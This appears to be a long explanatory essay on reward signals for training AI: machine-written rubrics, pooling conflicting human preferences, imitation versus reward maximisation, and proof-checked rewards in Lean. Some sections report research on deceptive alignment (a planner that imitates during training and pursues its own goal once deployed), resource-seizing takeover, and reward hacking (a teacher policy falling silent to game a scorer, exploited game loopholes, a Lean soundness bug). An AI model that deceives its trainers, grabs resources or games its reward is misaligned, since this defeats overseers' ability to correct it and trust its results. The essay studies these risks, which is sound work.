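Researchers took published scientific papers, removed one section from each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. When the models were asked only whether the original or the replacement was better, they chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. GPT-5.6 also wrote a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each missing section, and the AI version scored higher under these rubrics every time. The criteria listed claims and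 results that the section ought to convey, so a version gained marks for cramming in the whole paper, and the human author lost marks for leaving things out on purpose.

Li and colleagues corrected the rubrics with expert texts instead of new human judgements. They start with a prompt that tells a language model how to write rubrics. A second model receives the scores that the resulting rubrics give to expert and AI sections, analyses the cases where the AI scored higher, and revises the prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favour. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for AI sections. The revised rubrics reward selective content, concision and keeping to the purpose of the section. The gap between human papers and GPT-5.6 was also wider for strong papers (1.39 points) than for weak ones (0.37), which suggests that the rubrics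 measure quality as well as signs of machine authorship.

The researchers then used the rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. After training it, they drew up new rubrics against its latest writing. The procedure resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with the expert texts as demonstrations. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the model rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for sections of papers and from 2.8 to 8.2 for continuing published stories, ahead of every frontier model tested. On Wikipedia articles it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a training judge that was too weak to tell the articles apart.

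These scores come from the same kind of rubric that the model trained on, so blind comparisons by people are better evidence. Judges preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model by 16 to 2 on sections of papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. However, the judges were the researchers, they made few comparisons, and they did not compare the trained model with the human originals in these tests. The rubrics also missed some things, such as sentence length. In stories, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Adding a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation reduced the average to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

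Expert texts can thus do much of what judgements were meant to do, but someone had to decide which texts were good. Li and colleagues relied on prizes for novelists, Wikipedia's quality grades and a selection of well-written papers, all of which record earlier human judgements of finished work.

### One reward model for people who disagree

Choosing between expert and general readers is partly a choice about whose preferences a system should serve. Leike and colleagues describe training for a single user and leave open both that question and how to trade one person's preferences off against another's. A chatbot has many users and usually one reward model for all of them.

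The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score and attributes all disagreement to chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the underlying assumption that judges are interchangeable and their conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common truth. This assumption is reasonable for physicians trying to identify the same illness, but not for people who like different stories.

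Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways. Of 100 people, 60 are better off by 1 unit with answer A than with answer B, and the other 40 are worse off by 3. Each person compares the answers once and picks the one that is better for them, so 60% of the comparisons favour A. The reward model fits this share when

$$R(A) - R(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

and it therefore ranks A higher. The total effect on the 100 people of giving A instead of B is

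$$60 \times 1 - 40 \times 3 = -60$$

so B is better by 60 units. If the 40 people lost 300 units each, the fitted gap would still be 0.41, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and not by how much.

Reinforcement learning then widens the majority's lead. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot gives answer A about 98% of the time, so the 40 people who wanted B almost never get it.

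*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their judgements makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

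Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO, so dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

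Borda count makes the ranking depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the same 100 people also judge B2, a copy of B with one clumsy sentence, which everyone likes slightly less than B. Answer A beats both B and B2 with 60% of people, for an average of 60%. Answer B beats A with 40% and B2 with 100%, for an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-copies all the time, since they tend to phrase the same answer in many ways. They also note that Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Critics of the rule have long complained that it rewards blandness, which would be a particular drawback for fiction.

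Developers discard even more information when they take a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues say many do. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous verdict. Keeping every vote may not be enough to preserve this information in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided the judges as on pairs where the judges agreed, even when the training data included each judge's vote.

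The literary experiment suggests how pooling judgements would let general readers outvote a minority of experts. For each pair of passages, one by a human and one by a prompted AI, experts gave three verdicts on quality and general readers gave 19. About 53% of the pooled verdicts favour the AI. A single reward model fitted to them would tend to score the AI prose higher, even though the experts rejected it almost three times out of four.

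### Finding out how strongly people feel

One reply is to give each person a separate reward model, or to tell a shared model who is judging. For private matters such as an email or a bedtime story, this removes the conflict, because one reader can have A and another B. It takes more of each person's time, as the 500 judgements in Shaikh and colleagues' test suggest. It also doesn't help when everyone must share one answer. For example, a city that wants a chatbot to write one official leaflet still has to weigh the 60 people against the 40.

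Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range signals that something missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or instructions, affects the verdicts. They tested this on comparisons from two groups, one told to prefer helpful answers and the other harmless ones, and the model detected the conflict between the two instructions. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. If each person only said which answer they preferred, a developer can learn from a range of scores that people disagree about A and B, but not that the 40 care three times as much.

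To learn that, the developer needs more information from each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report how much an answer is worth to them and the model fits these numbers by least squares, its scores converge to the average over the population. In the example, it would learn that A is worse than B by 0.6 units per person. But the earlier experiments moved to comparisons because people gave inconsistent marks. Two people who value an answer equally may also give it different marks, and anyone who knows that the system averages the marks has a reason to exaggerate. Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences when comparisons are combined by Borda count.

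Two recent proposals try to measure strength of preference without asking for marks. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from an earlier result that average benefit is impossible to recover when each person makes only one comparison. If the same person compares the same pair of answers several times, how often they choose each one gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. This works only if people are somewhat inconsistent and don't repeat their last choice from memory.

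*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time a person takes to choose. It relies on a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up until the person decides, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. Under that model, choices and response times together give an unbiased estimate of the average preference. With long answers, differences in reading speed could easily make response times a less reliable measure of preference strength.

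Even with perfect measurements, the average is only one way to settle the conflict, and it would give all 100 people answer B against the wishes of 60. Halpern and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a question of values that cannot be settled by the training objective alone. The judgements supply the preferences, and a developer who fits a single reward model has chosen a way of combining them, even if unintentionally.

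### How well reward models predict taste in stories

All these methods need a model that can predict what people will like, and individual taste in fiction is hard to predict. The agreement figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that two general readers gave the same verdict on the quality of a human and a prompted AI passage about 55% of the time, and two experts about 77% of the time. If general readers split 66 to 34 on every pair of passages, two of them would agree $0.66^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 55\%$ of the time. A model that doesn't know who is reading could then predict a general reader's verdict at most about 66% of the time. The same calculation for experts gives about 87%.

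Benchmarks of story preferences report higher accuracy because they measure agreement with a consensus. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four of the eight existing reward models they tested did worse than guessing. The best reached 49.7%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, reached 66.3%. The existing reward models also tended to favour AI stories over human ones. Xia and colleagues then trained a small model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it reached 75.0%.

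Little of this training data consists of people comparing two stories. About 6,000 pairs came from readership figures on a literary website, with the more widely read story counted as the better one. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version deliberately made worse using a language model. In about half of all the pairs, a language model chose the better story. Four language models also ranked most of the stories in the benchmark. People checked these rankings, and ranked the stories themselves when the models strongly disagreed. The 75% figure is evidence that a specialised model can learn a broadly shared standard for stories, but it may partly reflect the preferences of the language models that helped set that standard.

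*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that writes criteria for each request before comparing two answers. These might include atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting card. On LitBench, a collection of paired stories where guessing gives 50%, the model scored 80.7%, compared with 73.1% for the best general model tested. On greetings it scored 99.4%. But Wei and colleagues describe the measure as agreement with strong AI judges, so these scores are weak evidence about human readers.

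*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) also turns each request into a rubric. A model proposes 15 to 20 criteria and merges them into five to eight. The writing model sees the rubric before it starts and is rewarded on the same criteria. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks scored by an automatic judge, a small model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 on a scale of 0 to 1. The gain suggests that a machine can write down much of what a request calls for. But Li and colleagues found that machine-written rubrics could score AI prose above experts' work in every case, so a higher score from an automatic judge does not show that readers would prefer the writing.

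## The case for demonstrations

Training against a score, whether from an automatic judge or a model of human approval, searches for whatever scores highest. Some of what it finds will be good work, but some will score well only because of a mistake in the scoring. A system trained to copy people doesn't search this way. If the person it copies would never talk a customer into a bad purchase, a faithful copy won't either. This is the main reason to keep copying people on hard tasks. Supporters also argue that copying can take a machine further than critics think.

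### What a good copy would never do

In his Arbital essay on mimicry, Christiano describes what he calls a copycat. A copycat robot, for example, does what it predicts its user would do if they were operating it by remote control. Christiano hoped that a copycat would carry out a catastrophic plan only if its user would.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the same reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so a system that did both would be a poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, an advanced one should be less likely to do this. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which training makes as competent as possible, and they want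 regulators to treat the two differently.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, including one from the AI researcher David Krueger. He argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", and that learning algorithms favour simple explanations. An imitator that sees competent people at work might therefore learn the simpler idea, and the best possible way to achieve X may begin with taking control of every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever pursued a goal like that. Someone who wants to write a good paper may spend hours on the wording, but they don't try to conquer the world to make sure the paper is good. The imitator also has to explain all of its data, and it is simpler to suppose that people act like people in every situation than that they act optimally in a few special ones.

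Another objection adapts an argument about deceptive alignment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner would imitate people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the planner would need to believe in a world that continues after its current prediction, and predicting human actions doesn't require that belief. Second, training would remove the planner. The network must already have a part that works out what a human would do, and the planner would only pass on the result during training. That task is trivial, so the planner's parameters would be more useful for something else. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to make if the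 two parts share parameters.

Cohen and Hutter base these replies on reasoning about what training would tend to produce, and they offer no experiments to support them. Their conclusion is also narrow, because a perfect copy of a person can still lie or make a bad investment, as people do.

The argument assumes that the imitation is good. Christiano thinks most realistic systems won't be able to match people exactly in any rich domain, so, like the block-stacking robot, they may do things their users never would. This defeats the general promise but weakens the claim about extinction less, because errors like knocking over blocks fall far short of taking over the world. However, both of Christiano's remedies, inverse reinforcement learning and maximising a rater's score, make the system search for high scores again.

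### Using a copy to restrain a maximiser

Developers of language models already combine imitating humans with maximising reward. In RLHF, a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a model that learned mainly by predicting human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty may not constrain a capable system.

An imitator in an unfamiliar situation doesn't know what its demonstrator would do there, so it has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes this action has an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, but its divergence from the imitator is only

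$$\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$$

A penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1 subtracts 0.69 from the policy's reward. If the action earns more than that, training will favour it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a policy can earn almost the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safe the demonstrator was. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising.

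They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning then trained the teacher's side to draw out student replies that an automatic scorer would rate as positive. The researchers capped the total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the teacher could stay silent while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

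A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher better than the one with a budget of 20 in 88.7% of cases. The experiment showed a maximiser exploiting behaviour to which an imitator assigned a small but nonzero probability, though the failure was mild and the experiment did not test the theory's claim about near-maximal reward.

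Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it keeps, anything the demonstrator would never do gets a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute this at a practical scale. If no person can perform the task, nobody can supply the action when the imitator asks for help, either. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but they accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a system achieves.

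### Doing better than the demonstrator

Copying alone can remove errors that different people make independently. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in chess by training three models to predict the next move in online games. The models were trained on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers then lowered the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely moves. The 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed the players it had learned from.

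Games by players rated up to 1500 varied less than those by the weaker groups, which probably left fewer errors to cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalisation. They studied both using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and found that diverse data helped here too.

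A machine can try to improve on what people do, rather than only remove their errors, by inferring what they were aiming for. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning often fails to do this because it looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If a clumsy demonstrator gets a robot to walk nine metres before it falls, the algorithm may infer that the goal is to walk nine metres. Suppose instead that the algorithm is given three attempts, of two, five and nine metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward for each metre walked fits this ranking, and it also gives a thirty-metre walk a higher total than any of the three attempts.

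*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. T-REX cuts pairs of shorter clips from the demonstrations and trains a network to give a higher total reward to the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as RLHF. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward, without anyone having to judge the policy's own attempts.

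Ranking demonstrations is still a form of judgement, so the same group tried to do without it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, which makes its own ranking:

1. Train a policy to copy the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run this policy with increasing amounts of noise, so that it takes a random action 25% of the time, then 50%, and so on.
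3. Rank the resulting attempts by noise, with the least noisy as the best.
4. Learn a reward function from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on it.

Features that fade as the noise increases probably matter to the goal. Those that appear equally often at every noise level probably don't.

The table compares each method's score on Atari games with the score of the best demonstration it received. The two methods started from different demonstrations, and the scores are for the best of three training runs.

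| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

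D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. These results show that learning from demonstrations can surpass the demonstrator, but the demonstrators had a lot of room for improvement, since most were game-playing programs whose training the researchers had stopped early. With demonstrations from novice human players and rankings based on the true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

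T-REX needs a roughly correct ranking of the demonstrations. When the researchers paid people online to compare demonstrations, between 63% and 88% of the rankings agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In the robot tasks, assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones also worked fairly well. D-REX needs a copied policy that is clearly better than random and gets worse as noise increases.

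Both methods also assume that the learned reward keeps pointing the right way beyond the demonstrations. The D-REX study gives a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator's average:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable total reward and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's average. $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. The guarantee then applies only if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by more than 2 plus whatever $\epsilon_\Phi$ adds, so it does not cover an excellent demonstrator.

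The gains weaken the safety argument for copying. In Q*bert, the T-REX policy earned its score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration had shown. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. Both tricks raised the game score, so they counted as successes. But a policy that maximises an inferred reward is not limited to what its demonstrators would do.

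*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from demonstrators of unknown and unequal skill. It treats each person's record as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal actions, and assumes that people differ only in the proportions. A network learns to predict who performed each action, and the method uses these predictions to estimate each person's skill and the probability that each action is optimal. In simulated tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal, the resulting policy performed about as well as one trained on the optimal actions alone. An expert has to answer at least one question, because the method cannot determine from the records which of the two kinds of action is the good one.

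This method relies on someone doing the right thing occasionally. Ranked demonstrations may work even if nobody has succeeded, because ranking the failures might indicate what improvement looks like. But this requires some failures to look better than others. Someone also has to check that extrapolating beyond the demonstrations worked. In the Atari experiments, the hidden game scores provided this check. If a task has no score and nobody can perform it, people would have to judge the result.

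### Copying a person who has help

Christiano suggested another way to extend imitation, which is to copy a person who works with AI help. The resulting system can then help the person with harder tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* presented this as a way to teach goals "beyond human scale". People show the machine how to break a task into smaller parts, and don't need to perform the whole task or write a reward function.

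Suppose someone wants to know whether a 1,000-page report supports its conclusion, but only has time to read ten pages. A model first learns to answer questions about ten pages as she would. She then takes a 100-page section, gives ten pages to each of ten copies of the model, and combines their answers. A new model learns to imitate this process, so it can answer questions about 100 pages by itself. In the next round, she divides the full report among ten copies of the new model. In each round, the person works with copies of the current model (amplification), and a new model learns to do what they did together (distillation).

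In imitative amplification, distillation works by copying. In approval-based amplification, the assisted person instead rates the new model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to earn high ratings.

Hubinger prefers the imitative version because its ideal result is easier to understand. A perfect imitator would behave like a large tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting the people below. These people could still make mistakes, but we can reason about what they would do and give them careful instructions. The ideal result of the approval-based version is a tree in which people alternate with models trained to get their approval, and Hubinger thinks human approval is easy to game. He thinks better training would bring an imitator closer to a target he considers safe, but would make an approval-trained model better at finding answers that get more approval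 than they deserve.

He considers a compromise in which the person writes her own answer first and then rates how close the model's answer comes to it. He doubts this would help, because she still sees the model's answer, and it may change her mind.

William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the two versions are closer than they look. If the person may use any method, she can tell her assistants to search through every possible answer and pick the one that they rate highest. Let $A(X, Y)$ be the assisted person's rating of answer $X$ to question $Y$. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, a model that imitates this search and one trained on approval would both end up giving the answer

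$$X^* = \arg\max_X A(X, Y)$$

If there is an answer that fools the assisted person into giving it the top rating, both models will find it.

In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah objected that this procedure is reinforcement learning by random search. Imitation would mean recording the answers the assisted person gives and training a model on them. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that if the assisted person searches only a few answers for safety, a good imitator should do the same. William_S replied that the person can search without limit by default. Instructions could forbid this, but the system might then become less capable, and someone would have to work out what a safe, limited search looks like.

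The argument for convergence therefore fails if the imitated process excludes open-ended search, and Hubinger's preference makes most sense in that case. Without such a search, though, people may be unable to solve some problems by dividing up the work. Hubinger accepts that imitative amplification might be less capable than its rivals, but argues for trying it first because of its safety.

When OpenAI proposed the method, the company had tested it only on simple algorithmic problems, so there was little evidence that it worked. Errors can also build up, so the person would need to build in checks. If each ten-page reading in the example is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 readings are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. And if she and her assistants together become much more capable than the model that has to copy them, the model faces the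 same problem as the block-stacking robot.

Amplification answers the objection that no single person can perform a task, provided that people can divide it into parts they can handle. It doesn't help when the task needs an insight that none of them would have, however many people there are. An approval-based system could find that insight by trial and error, though the assisted person would still have to recognise it.

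### How much a demonstration tells

A demonstration shows a whole course of action, while a comparison shows only which of two results someone preferred. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and calls it much less informative than a demonstration. If it takes three bits on average for a model to pin down each word of a 300-word answer, the answer contains 900 bits, the most that 900 comparisons could provide. This may partly explain why a few sample emails taught a personal style so efficiently.

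But most of those 900 bits may have nothing to do with what makes the answer good. Some encode the writer's choice of "but" over "however" or the order of two equally good examples. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes this point about supervised fine-tuning, where a model has to absorb many bits but only a fraction of them affect its performance. A reward supplies far fewer bits, at most one per attempt if it only marks success or failure, but it separates the details that matter from those that don't.

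A few well-chosen comparisons can also reveal a lot about the reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out every set of weights that would predict the opposite choice. The D-REX study calculates that random constraints of this kind each remove half of the remaining possibilities on average. Seven would then eliminate about 99% of the original possibilities, because $2^7 = 128$. Real comparisons are less informative, since people make mistakes and many pairs repeat what earlier ones revealed.

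Demonstrations and judgements can also be used in sequence. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a method for robots that starts with demonstrations, which give a broad but noisy picture of what the person wants, and then uses comparisons to settle the details. According to its analysis, this order is the most efficient for collecting data. The greater information in demonstrations is here a reason to start with them and add judgements later.

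For a task that no person can perform, even with help, the number of bits in the data is a poor guide to how useful it is for learning the task. A recording of a failed attempt contains as many bits as a recording of a success, but much of what the machine learns from it is how to fail. A comparison between two of the machine's own attempts provides at most one bit, but if the judge can tell which is better, that bit can be about an attempt better than any a person could have demonstrated.

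## The case for rewards that need no human judge

For some tasks, a program can supply that bit instead of a judge. A won game of Go, a function that passes its tests and a computer-checked proof all count as successes, whether or not anyone looks at them. Although supporters of verifiable rewards think the argument for judgements overlooks such cases, its first premise, that nobody can write a reward function that captures the task, excludes them. But that premise may be false more often than the argument implies. If programs can score enough important tasks, including some beyond human ability, only the remaining tasks need judgements.

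### How a program scores an answer

Suppose a language model is learning to solve problems such as "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7?" The training data contain the problem and its answer, 128, but no worked solution. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with 128. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
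3. The learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It makes the text of the above-average attempts more probable and the text of the others less probable.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula that a widely used algorithm, GRPO, applies in step 3. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts, the attempt's advantage is

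$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. As with human judgements, the model has to produce something worth rewarding by trial and error. The program also doesn't check the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 128 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

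Code can be checked with a test suite instead of a reference answer. If the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, a program can run the function on lists whose medians are known and check the results. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2.

For proofs, the program can be Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from what came before. Lean needs the statement but no reference proof to compare against, so it can certify a proof that nobody has found before.

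### Go and DeepSeek-R1

Go provided the best-known early example. The first version of AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and without anyone judging its moves. It began with random moves and played against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game under the rules. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

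Language models followed with mathematics and code, where programs can check the results. Yang and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples of models that became strong in these fields. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first showing it worked solutions. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. For the released model, however, DeepSeek added worked examples and a reward model for general helpfulness, so its training also relied on demonstrations and judgements.

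### What makes a task easy to train on

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
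4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that the 11 fit without overlapping and measure the outer hexagon, so this problem meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, tackles such problems by guessing and checking on a very large scale. What it learns doesn't have to help with other problems, because the goal is to solve this one.

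At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it makes people healthier. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it comes far too slowly for training by trial and error. Taste in stories fails the first condition. A person can compare two clips of a robot in a few seconds, but cannot judge thousands of pairs at once. A reward model can, though its scores track quality less closely than the person's judgements do.

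Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good test suite lets someone check code without reading it. But somebody has to solve the problem to write an answer key, so training beyond human ability benefits more from checks that need no known answer, such as the rules of Go, the measurement of a hexagon or Lean's kernel.

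As evidence for his law, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that almost all the popular ones of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. However, he adds that a benchmark that did not meet them would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers have therefore measured progress mostly on tasks that are easy to check, and the results provide little evidence of how much slower progress has been on other tasks.

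### Proofs too long to read

In 2026, computers began checking proofs that no person could read in full. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

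Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million in funding over five years for his own project to formalise the theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's 13.4 million lines and checked them with a separate program, and that the proof passed. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole library of mathematics.

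The classification of finite simple groups is longer still. Groups describe symmetry, finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification proves that a certain list of these building blocks is complete. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than 16 months to finish it. Lean's kernel checked every logical step, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026).

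Lean's check was stricter on this material than decades of human refereeing, and the work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the project had to prove another way.

Both projects started from proofs that people had already published, so they are better evidence about checking proofs than about discovering them. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the formal proof. The classification project did produce one new result in group theory, which Axiom used in its proof.

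### What people still have to decide

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the final statement, which is only a few lines long and reads much like the textbook version. If the statement had also required $a$ to be at least as large as $c$, Lean would still accept a proof, but the theorem would be trivial, because $a^n$ alone would already be at least as large as $c^n$.

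The statement of the classification takes more care because it depends on the definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in a definition could change what the theorem means without invalidating any step of the proof.

Asher also used AI agents to compare some of the intermediate results in the Fermat proof with the papers behind them. Several of the results covered only the special case the proof needed, or used different definitions from the papers. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error, but anyone who wants to use one of these results elsewhere has to read its exact statement.

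In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before people rely on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. This favours Lean, but nobody had yet run Buzzard's tests systematically on the papers that did have Lean code. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can make it accept a false proof. If a model is rewarded when Lean accepts its proofs, training will reinforce any trick that exploits such a bug.

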